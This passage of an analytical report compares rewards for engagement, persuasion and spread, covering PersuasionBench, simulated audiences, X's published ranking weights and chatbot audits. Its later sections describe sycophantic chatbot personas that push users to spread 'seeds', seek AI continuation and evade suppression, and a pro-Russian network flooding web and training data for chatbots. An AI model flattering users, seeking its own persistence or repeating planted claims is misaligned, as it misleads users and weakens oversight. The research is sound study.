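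They then found about 1.57 million pairs of tweets with similar meanings but clearly different numbers of likes, each pair posted by the same account within 45 days. The design resembles Tan, Lee and Pang's comparison of reworded tweets, though here the wording within a pair can differ more and the tweets can be weeks apart. After the filtering, the hour and day of posting explained only 1.3% of the variation in likes.

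Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict likes and to rewrite less-liked tweets as more-liked ones. The trained versions picked the more-liked tweet in a pair 76% to 81% of the time, compared with 60% to 62% for GPT-4o when given ten examples.

A simulated audience called the Oracle, another copy of Vicuna trained on all the pairs, including the test pairs, judged the rewritten tweets. Its verdicts imply that the best trained model would beat GPT-4o about 58% of the time. But the Oracle and the trained model both started as Vicuna and learned from the same tweets, so the Oracle may favor that model's tweets. The verdicts also imply that the more-liked human tweets would beat GPT-4o's about 64% of the time. The abstract reverses this result, giving GPT-4o's loss rate as only 36%.

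A like shows that somebody approved of a tweet, which is weak evidence of persuasion. Many people who follow a software company already use its products, so their likes may not reflect a change of mind. PersuasionBench has no control group and no record of what users believed beforehand. It also compares total likes rather than likes per view, so a tweet can score higher because more people saw it.

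Singh and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are predicting engagement, and reply that what the model learned from likes carries over to other tasks. One of these tasks involves persuasion. The AI company Anthropic had asked people for their opinion on an issue before and after they read an AI-written argument, and the models had to predict the second opinion from the first and the argument. The correlation with people's actual answers was 0.07 for the original Vicuna and 0.47 for the trained version.

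That is a large improvement, but GPT-4o reached 0.51 without being trained on likes, even though it was much worse at predicting them. If predicting likes and predicting opinion change were the same skill, the trained model should have been well ahead on both. The task also gives the model the person's initial opinion. Few people change their opinion much after reading one argument, so a model could do quite well by repeating the initial opinion, and the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

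The other tasks are weaker evidence about persuasion. They include predicting how many people view a company's blog posts, which reflects reach, and how long they stay, which reflects engagement. Training on likes improved both predictions. Singh and colleagues also point out that models rank similarly across the tasks, but this may be because more capable models are better at all of them.

### Matching the name to the reward

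The three studies use familiar words for their goals, but their rewards would lead a model in different directions.

| Study | Goal as named | What earns a higher reward | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Sales, votes, engagement | More simulated readers choose the text over a rival | Approval |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | Engagement | More simulated users engage, each exposing their followers | Propagation |
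| Singh and colleagues | Persuasion | More likes than a similar tweet from the same account | Approval, mixed with reach |

The title or abstract of such a paper is therefore a poor guide to what its model learned. The information is usually in the instructions to the simulated readers, the labelling rule or the scoring code. Imagining a reader for whom only one outcome changes also helps. A reader who is convinced by a tweet but doesn't like it adds nothing to a PersuasionBench score, while a loyal customer adds to the score by liking every tweet. In Coppolillo and colleagues' network, a delighted reader with no followers counts as one user, however long they spend on the post.

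El and Zou's finding about populist language holds for texts that win a forced choice, even though the reward's name is misleading. But it is not evidence that training for engagement, in the sense of holding attention, makes a model more populist.

### How closely simulated readers match people

Even when the reward measures the right thing, simulated readers may not respond as people would. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who check a simulation against people in one setting and then trust it in a related one. For example, El and Zou's human check on sales pitches is weak evidence that their simulated voters respond as real voters would.

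Hullman and colleagues review several large comparisons. In one, Hewitt and colleagues used a language model to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 with the real effects. In another, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants and found a correlation of about 0.5. Both sets of simulations overestimated the size of the effects. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a simulated audience reacts to changes that real readers would ignore, it will reward a model for making those changes.

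The most direct evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, a news publisher that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. *LOLA*, a study of 17,681 of these tests, found that asking a language model to pick the catchiest headline worked poorly. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested models on 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. When asked which headline it would click, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After training on clicks from earlier tests, it was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right 72.1% of the time without such training.

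The untrained Qwen favoured headlines with question marks, but real readers clicked on them less. A headline writer trained on that model's choices would learn to write questions, which would get fewer clicks. Simulating several personas may not help. Jung and An cite a study in which a panel of ten personas ranked Upworthy headlines less accurately than a single generic reader did.

The figure of 86.5% applies to pairs with a clear winner. Jung and An's trained model succeeded 46% of the time when it had to pick the best headline in a whole test, usually from about four. Accuracy also depended on which behaviour the model predicted. Given pictures from the videos, a model trained on likes could tell which of two new short videos had more likes per view 78% of the time, compared with 58% for a model that was prompted without this training. For viewing time, even a trained model was right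 only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Viewing time is apparently hard to predict from text, so a simulated audience that reads only text would be a poor source of rewards for engagement. Jung and An did not test sharing or changes of belief.

Hullman and colleagues recommend correcting simulations with human data. In the simplest version, researchers collect $N$ simulated answers and also put $n$ of the questions to people. They then estimate the human average as

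$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{y}_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\hat{y}_i\right),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is a simulated answer and $y$ a person's. Suppose simulated readers prefer a new text in 60% of 10,000 comparisons, but in the 500 that people also judged, the simulation's figure is 4 points too high. The corrected estimate is 56%.

This works for measuring a finished model if the questions that people answer are a fair sample of the rest. It helps less during training, because the model keeps changing what it writes and may move towards texts that the simulated readers overrate, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A correction based on earlier drafts would not account for that shift, so researchers would need to keep asking people about new drafts.

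El and Zou point out that the mismatch between simulated audiences and people would matter less if AI assistants started choosing products on people's behalf. A seller's audience would then be a language model, and the seller's simulated customers would need to resemble the assistant rather than the person who pays.

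## X's feed: one score from likes, replies, reposts and viewing time

X's ranking system predicts how each real user will react to a post, based on what that user has done before, whereas a simulated audience predicts how readers in general will react. The system predicts many actions, some that show attention and some that pass the post on, and combines these predictions into one score, which it uses to fill the "For You" feed.

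### How X calculates the score

When a user opens the feed, the system collects candidate posts, about 1,500 of them in 2023. A model then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The score is a weighted sum,

$$S=\sum_k w_k\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that X gives it. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

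X, then still called Twitter, published the weights it used to score posts in its feed in 2023. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. According to Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a reply that the post's author answered had a weight of 75, and a report against the post had −369. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major platform had published such a formula before. But the company kept the trained models private, so outsiders could not work out why a particular post had reached a particular user.

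X released the code of a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). An update on 15 May added a version that outsiders could run (xAI, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, 2026). The new system makes its predictions with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, but adds them up in the same way as before. X published the weights on 13 August. This table sorts the actions by what they mainly reflect, using the list in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), which was copied from X's repository.

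| What it reflects | Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on | Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Passing on | Quoting it, or sending it by direct message | 5 each |
| Passing on | Using the share menu | 2 |
| Passing on | Reposting | 1 |
| Attention | Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Attention | Opening a link in it | 0.2 |
| Attention | Enlarging a photo, or opening a video | 0.05 each |
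| Attention | Each second of viewing time | 0.004 |
| Neither | Replying | 5 |
| Neither | Following the author | 4 |
| Neither | Liking | 0.5 |
| Neither | Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Neither | Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Neither | Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Neither | Reporting the post | −234 |

Replies are the hardest to classify as engagement, persuasion or propagation. Writing a reply takes attention, and the replier's followers may see it, but people reply to argue as well as to agree. Following an author puts the author's later posts in front of the user but doesn't pass the current post on.

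No term in the score measures a change of belief. Someone who silently reads a post and is convinced by it contributes the same viewing time as someone who reads it for just as long and doesn't believe it.

According to a comment in the code, the weights account for both how much X values an action and how often people take it. People rarely copy links, so that action needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of what other people have done, so the many users who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

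X keeps adjusting the weight it gives each action. By early December 2026, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who goes through each release with the help of a chatbot.

### Two posts with the same score

Suppose the system is scoring two posts for the same user. One is a long story that people read to the end but don't share. The other is a short safety warning that people glance at and send to their families. With the August weights, the predictions might be as follows.

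| Predicted action | Story: prediction | Story: points | Warning: prediction | Warning: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 30 seconds | 0.12 | 5 seconds | 0.02 |
| Click | 10% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Like | 4% | 0.02 | 8% | 0.04 |
| Reply | 0.4% | 0.02 | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| Repost | 0% | 0 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Copied link | 0% | 0 | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| **Score** | | **0.20** | | **0.20** |

The story and the warning rank equally, but the story gets 80% of its score from attention, while the warning gets 60% of its score from being passed on. If these predictions applied to each of 1,000 users and they behaved accordingly, the warning would get 40 reposts and four copied links, and the story would get none.

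Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the post subtracts 0.234, more than either post's score. After adding up the score, the system multiplies it by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code. If the user and the author follow each other, an original post gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5, which would raise both scores here to 0.26.

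### When likes make up for missing replies

In a weighted sum, one kind of reaction can always replace another at a fixed rate. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call this "engagement fungibility". They divide reactions into quick ones (likes and reposts), which take one click, and considered ones (replies and quotes), which require writing. With the 2023 weights, a post that was one percentage point less likely to get a reply would keep the same score if it were 27 points more likely to get a like.

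Li and Gao suspected that this helps unreliable sources. From 40.3 million posts about the 2024 American election, they labelled the roughly 2% that linked to a website on a list of low-credibility or mainstream sources. Among posts with the same total number of reactions, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on a typical low-credibility post and 46.4% on a typical high-credibility one.

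Li and Gao could not change X's ranking, so they built a simulation of it. They trained a small version of the 2023 ranking network to predict likes, replies, reposts and quotes from 18 features, such as the author's follower count and the time of day. The weighted sum of these predictions determined how many exposures each simulated post got, and random draws determined which exposures led to reactions. They adjusted the simulation until its reply counts matched the real ones, then changed only the scoring rule. With the original rule, low-credibility posts got 22.1% of the simulated exposures, close to their 20.6% share of real views.

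The rule that worked best reduces a post's score unless the model expects enough considered reactions:

$$S_{\text{new}}=S\cdot\sigma\left(\frac{S_{\text{slow}}-\theta}{c}\right).$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold, $c$ sets how gradual the reduction is, and $\sigma$ is the function that turned AdLlama's scores into probabilities. A post exactly at the threshold loses half its score. The rule more than halved the scores of 63.4% of low-credibility posts and 47.3% of high-credibility ones.

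The low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell modestly, by 5% with $\theta=1$ and 8% with $\theta=2$. Predicted reactions per exposure also rose, and the top fifth of the ranking stayed almost the same, so a platform might lose little by adopting the rule.

Changing the weights had much less effect than the threshold. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations. About three-quarters shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts, and only 1% had even half the threshold's effect. They explain that new weights change how fast likes replace replies but don't stop it from happening. X's new weights for replies and quotes made no detectable difference, but the simulation left out copied links, direct messages and viewing time, which X now also counts.

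Two of Li and Gao's results suggest that replacement is only part of the explanation. Setting the weights of likes and reposts to zero leaves nothing to replace a reply with, but this had only 6.9% of the threshold's effect. A threshold that required quick reactions instead seems to have had about two-thirds of the original threshold's effect. Any threshold of this kind widens the gap between high and low scores, and the high-credibility posts already had higher scores. Li and Gao respond that the two thresholds demote different posts, and that only the original demotes posts that depend on likes and reposts.

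The study's title also overstates the findings. Low-credibility posts averaged about a third as many real views as high-credibility ones, so the threshold increased a lead that credible sources already had. It also didn't single out false claims. When Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 posts, the threshold demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. The same was true of posts that users had corrected through Community Notes, X's public fact-checking system.

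The simulation reconstructs the 2023 system with far less data than X has, and the simulated users and authors never adapt. Real authors would have a reason to provoke replies, and a reply can be a two-word insult. Li and Gao call replies "thoughtful", which assumes that effort involves thought.

### What users said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Americans in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for each participant and the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together.

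The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side.

The researchers also asked participants, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so more use did not mean that people were getting the political posts they said they wanted.

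One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten posts that each person rated highest out of roughly 20. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because the ranking removed posts from the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before.

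When several posts had the same rating, choosing the least hostile reduced the attacks without adding posts from the reader's own side. A real platform would have far more than 20 posts to choose from, so it might also find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome. Ziv Epstein, whose team found that X promotes posts that clash with users' values, sees a similar danger that the team's own tool for re-ranking feeds by those values could simply echo people's tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

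### Whether the ranking changes beliefs

Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a post, which doesn't show whether a feed changes their views for longer. Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a seven-week experiment on X with 4,965 participants. The algorithm affected only the about 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed.

Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. There was no change in which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. The shift is larger than the 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues' chatbot produced with eight weeks of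 covert remarks, although the two studies measured different opinions.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the views of people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. Users who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those activists' posts in a chronological feed. This could also explain why Facebook and Instagram users' politics stayed the same when researchers took the algorithm away. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

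Because users were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that a feed can change beliefs even though its score contains no term for belief. That is persuasion as defined here, though nobody had to choose it as a goal. The direction of the change depended on what the algorithm promoted. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, liberal posts were 3% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

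The experiment can't show that the weights for likes and replies caused this. It tested the whole feed, which also brought in posts from strangers and, as Narayanan found in the code, multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. To isolate the weights, X would have to change them for a random group of users and survey everyone afterwards. Unlike the 2023 formula, the 2026 formula includes a term for following an author, with a weight of 4, so it directly rewards the action that probably helped the effect persist.

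### Writing for the score

A developer could use the score to train a content-generating system. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker and the score outside the company, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. If the developer also had a model that predicts users' actions from an unpublished draft, they could use X's weights to combine those predictions into a reward for training or best-of-n sampling.

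Such a system would pursue whichever action was easiest to increase. With the August weights, any one of these changes adds 0.05 points:

- 12.5 more seconds of viewing time
- 10 more likes per 100 viewers
- one more reply per 100 viewers
- one more copied link per 400 viewers

The easiest way to raise the score might be a longer story for one audience and an argument for another. The system could therefore switch between holding attention and getting posts shared without any change in its reward.

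The negative weights limit how much provocation can raise a post's score. If an insulting post gains one reply per 100 viewers but also makes one viewer in 860 choose "not interested", the negative weight cancels the gain in score. A system trained on the full score would learn to provoke people who enjoy an argument and avoid those who would mute the author.

Mick reports that X now also labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that its documentation describes removing the points for whichever reaction a post asks for. One switch is missing from the public code, so he can only infer that the penalty is active. If it is, a post that says "paste if you agree", as many copied posts on Facebook did, could now lose its points for sharing. A system trained under this rule would have to get replies without asking for them, perhaps by including a mistake that readers want to correct.

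A system rewarded only with this score would gain nothing from persuading people unless they also reacted. A health agency that used the score as its only reward might get a post that thousands of people argue about and nobody believes. If it rewarded only a measured change in belief, it might get a convincing post that X shows to hardly anyone. The score is also only a rough guide to views. Narayanan warns that doubling a post's score can increase its reach by more or less than a factor of two, because reach also depends on how users respond and how the algorithm reacts to them.

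## Spreading through chatbots: copied personas and the Pravda network

In 2025, observers described two cases in which chatbots seemed to help content spread, although there is no sign that any developer had rewarded a model for this. In one, users shared prompts that made other people's chatbots take on a similar personality. In the other, a network of pro-Russian websites published millions of articles that few people read but chatbots sometimes cited.

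### From a long conversation to a public post

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described copied chatbot personalities, or "personas", after looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mainly on Reddit. The personas shared some unusual themes, including spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Lopez called them "spiral personas". Nearly all the cases could be traced to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o.

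In a typical case, a heavy ChatGPT user reported that their AI had "awakened" in April 2025. In May they introduced the persona to online groups about AI consciousness, with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. They stopped posting about their earlier interests, and the chatbot wrote most of their comments.

By June many of these users had started a project with the persona. Some wrote "seeds", prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others wrote "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restore it later or move it to another company's model. Users also set up websites and discussion groups, campaigned for AI rights and posted more manifestos, many explicitly meant to enter future models' training data.

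The three goals appear here as successive steps. The user keeps returning to the chatbot (engagement), comes to believe it is conscious (persuasion, if the conversations caused the belief), and then posts text that leads other people to similar personas (propagation). OpenAI wanted people to return to ChatGPT, and the GPT-4o update rewarded users' approval, but neither of these rewarded the model for getting text copied. The aim of getting text copied came later, when users and their chatbots wrote seeds and, according to Lopez, tested them.

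A seed needs two kinds of host, a person who posts it and a model that responds to it. Suppose that 1,000 people see a seed, 20 of them paste it into a chatbot, and the persona appears for 10. If one of those 10 then posts a seed that another 1,000 people see, the reproduction number is 1, even though 980 of the first 1,000 ignored it. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked, the same rate as in this example. If only a quarter worked, the reproduction number would fall to 0.5. A developer could therefore stop the spread by changing the model, even if users behaved the same way.

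### Copies, or the same model repeating itself

Personas can resemble one another without being copies, as Sperber argued about culture in general. Some users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own insights, so Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. If thousands of people have long mystical conversations with the same model, it may bring up spirals with many of them, and their posts would then seem to have spread from person to person even if nobody had copied anything. Some copying certainly took place, because users often began with a seed in the transcripts Lopez found, but there were too few transcripts to show how common this was.

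The timing is also inconclusive. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025, then a few, then a surge at the start of April. Lopez mainly blames OpenAI's 27 March update to GPT-4o, because ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the notoriously sycophantic update both came after the surge began. That is a reasonable guess, but cases can also surge without any change in the model once people start copying one another.

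Interest fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. This would be expected whether GPT-4o had been producing the personas by itself or had been the model that responded best to seeds.

Searching public accounts also makes the last step look more common than it was. Someone who had the same conversations and told nobody would not appear in the search. Lopez did not count the cases or estimate how many users stayed silent, so we can't tell from the collection what share of long conversations led to a belief in an awakened AI, or what share of believers posted about it. Lopez also writes that the phases did not always come in this order, and that the month-by-month arrangement is partly for the sake of the story.

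Users copied some of the material without understanding it. In one exchange between two personas, the messages switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read without a decoder, and the users apparently kept passing them back and forth. Like reposted sentences, exact copies of symbols did not carry a fixed meaning. When Lopez gave several models a message made of emojis and other symbols and asked what it meant, one interpreted it as a spiritual teaching, another as advice on protecting human imagination while using machines, and a third said it had no clear meaning.

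### Parasites, believers and fans

Lopez calls a persona a parasite when it harms the user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs, and thinks most of these personas are harmful. As in biology, the word does not imply intention.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected to the parasite comparison, arguing that people who believe an AI is a conscious being in trouble will naturally post on its behalf, which the commenter called "misguided altruism". The commenter likened the comparison to describing Christianity as a strange text that gets its hosts to build churches, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Another commenter found this kind of description useful because it applies whether or not the beliefs are true. The first commenter replied that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to pass them on.

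Lopez agrees that many users act out of altruism or curiosity, but thinks chatbots also inflated their sense of their own importance. Lopez believes the relationship between a chatbot and its user can be parasitic even when the user is willing.

Users' motives determine whether persuasion is driving propagation. If people post seeds because they believe the AI is conscious, those who stop believing will probably stop posting. But some may be role-playing, and others may enjoy belonging to a fandom with its own art and vocabulary, so they could spread a seed without believing any of it. Lopez thinks most users take the ideas at least somewhat seriously, and many said they were grieving when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Fans also grieve for fictional characters, though, and Lopez notes that users often set out to produce a persona and then want to show it off. We can't tell from public posts alone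 how many users were believers.

### What the parasite comparison predicts

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay published some months later, treats the pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it spreads at users' expense.

A parasite that spreads through long contact does badly if it quickly disables its host, while one that can survive outside the host can do more harm and still spread. According to the essay, chatbot personas are likely to follow a similar pattern. Those in private relationships should become fairly harmless, because they depend on the user coming back. Those that get users to post constantly, or to fill the web with text for future models, should do more damage.

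Its most testable prediction is that distinct strains will develop, each suited to one route, such as private relationships or posts on Reddit. If the personas still all looked alike in late 2026, or if individual personas used several routes at once, that would count against the comparison. It is now late 2026, and Lopez's accounts from 2025 provide a baseline for the test. In those accounts the routes were thoroughly mixed, and the same users often posted manifestos, shared seeds and ran discussion groups.

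However, the essay also says that strains may take longer to appear if few people are involved, which could explain away a negative result. A positive result would also be weak evidence, because ordinary fandoms split into groups with different habits too. A link between route and harm would be stronger evidence, but it would be hard to measure because harmless private relationships are rarely noticed.

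The essay also predicts that demands for AI rights and continued existence will outlast the spirals and alchemical symbols, and that personas will become harder to detect within months if developers try to suppress them. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 makes the prediction about symbols harder to test. The symbols might disappear because they didn't help the personas spread, or just because the model that kept producing them was gone.

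### A news network with few readers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and is separate from Pravda.ru.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) brought the Pravda network wide attention. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the network had 150 sites and published about 3.6 million articles a year. Two of its English-language sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month each, and its accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. If the other sites had similar traffic, the network would publish about two articles for every visitor.

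The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but not that the network's operators had adopted it. The operators may have had other reasons for publishing so much. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a reply to NewsGuard in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

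An AI model can act as a host for these articles in two ways. If developers train the model on the articles, it may retain their claims for as long as it is in use. If the model searches the web before answering, it only has to find an article at that moment, because the website stores it.

There is some evidence that the articles reach training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that they appear in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that there are signs that models have absorbed them. But developers can remove such pages before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers did this with the network's sites. Most of the audits test chatbots that can search the web, so it is hard to tell whether a model learned something in training or just found it online.

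### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues both asked chatbots about false claims that the network had spread.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, repeated in two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 34% | 5% |
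| Linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The audits found links to the network at fairly similar rates but differed much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims, probably in part because their questions were worded differently. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then in the style of someone trying to produce misinformation. For example, it asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it easier to answer no.

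The third style accounted for 150 of NewsGuard's 450 answers, so the overall rate of 34% is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. But some of the false answers came from questions that weren't loaded. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes.

The scoring differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and merely urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also tested fewer chatbots, and did so after NewsGuard's report had given companies a reason to fix the problem.

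### Gaps in the news

Alyukov and colleagues' main argument rests on which questions produced links to the network. Three of their questions concerned famous claims that major news organisations had debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to the network. All 34 links came from questions about obscure claims, such as that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network when they are asked about a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

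But a deliberate campaign could produce the same pattern, because flooding the web should work best where there is least competition. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, because no reliable source will have covered it beforehand. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish fighter pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine in January 2025. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit such gaps, but point out that the Pravda network republishes almost everything, whether or not other media have covered it. This weakens the case that its operators choose topics to fool chatbots, but the articles are no less likely to turn up when a chatbot finds nothing else.

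The study's figures also suggest that links and false answers have partly different causes. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet never linked to the network. Copilot provided 28 of the 34 links, and most answers with links did not support the false claim.

Later audits confirm that the choice of questions strongly affects the results. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used questions on topics that pro-Kremlin sites covered and mainstream media did not. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the sites' contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though often with a warning or a note of the source. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral Large in about 34%.

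At the other extreme, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) covers nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 automatically generated questions. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. This is the best evidence on how the models usually behave, because it uses many questions that the researchers did not pick by hand.

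Russian propaganda can also reach chatbots without the Pravda network. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found sources linked to the Russian state in 18% of 300 answers about the war, but only two links to the Pravda network. Such state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

Blocking particular sites may therefore not remove their claims. In a small test of Claude, GDI blocked 191 sites, and the number of answers that drew on search results containing any of those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but models can evidently find the same claims elsewhere.

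### How far a claim can travel without an audience

All these rates come from questions that researchers chose. To estimate how many people see the network's claims, researchers would also need to know how often real users ask about such topics. If people asked chatbots a billion questions a day, one in 10,000 was about a claim from the network, and 5% of those answers repeated it, chatbots would add about 150,000 exposures a month. The network's 150 sites would need an average of 1,000 visitors each to match that. If only one question in a million was about such a claim, chatbots would add just 1,500 exposures. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish combined data on how people use chatbots, which would help to narrow this range.

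A chatbot can expose users to the Pravda network's articles without endorsing them. NewsGuard found a chatbot that correctly denied that Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, but listed three of the network's articles among its sources. A user might click on one of the links and believe the article, or might only read the denial. None of these audits measured what users believed afterwards, so they provide no evidence of persuasion.

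Most chatbot answers also reach just one person, so the chain ends there unless that person repeats the claim. A claim sourced on Wikipedia can spread further, because many people read its pages and developers train models on them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used the network's sites as sources. Still, the network's millions of articles reflect how much its operators publish, and don't show that its reproduction number is near 1. If the operators stopped publishing, the claims might soon stop reaching new hosts.

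Spiral personas relied much more on people than the Pravda network does. To the extent that they spread by copying, they did so because a small group of users gave them a lot of attention and then posted about them. The group could stay small as long as each active user brought in another. The Pravda network needs hardly any human attention, because software can both publish its articles and find them in searches. The articles can reach a chatbot's users even if no earlier reader found them interesting or convincing.

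## What clicks, viewing time, likes and shares each reward

Unlike the Pravda network, a system trained on a platform's records depends on readers' reactions, because they make up its reward. Platforms record some reactions before a person has read anything and others weeks later, and each kind can increase without any progress towards the developer's goal. Some of the most useful evidence comes from researchers who measured two outcomes for the same items, such as how many people shared an article and how many opened it.

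### Clicks

A platform records a click when someone opens an item, before they have read or watched it. A click therefore shows only that something caught the person's attention, as with AdLlama's advertisements. Clicks can rise while engagement falls if a headline leads people to expect something the article doesn't contain.

Clicks are also a poor guide to propagation. In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) followed articles from five large news outlets on Twitter for a month in 2015. Most links to these outlets used the link shortener bit.ly, which published click counts, so the researchers could compare 2.8 million shares with 9.6 million clicks. The 6% of articles with the most shares drew only 45% of the clicks. About 90% of the clicks went to roughly 9% of the articles, a group that combined the articles the outlets had tweeted themselves with the most-clicked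 of the rest.

Clicks also arrived later than shares. Most shares came within a few hours, but 70% of clicks came after the first hour and 18% in the second week, according to infoDOCKET's *New study highlights power of crowd to transmit news on Twitter* (2016). A developer who scored articles after an hour would miss most of their clicks.

### Viewing time and YouTube's change in 2012

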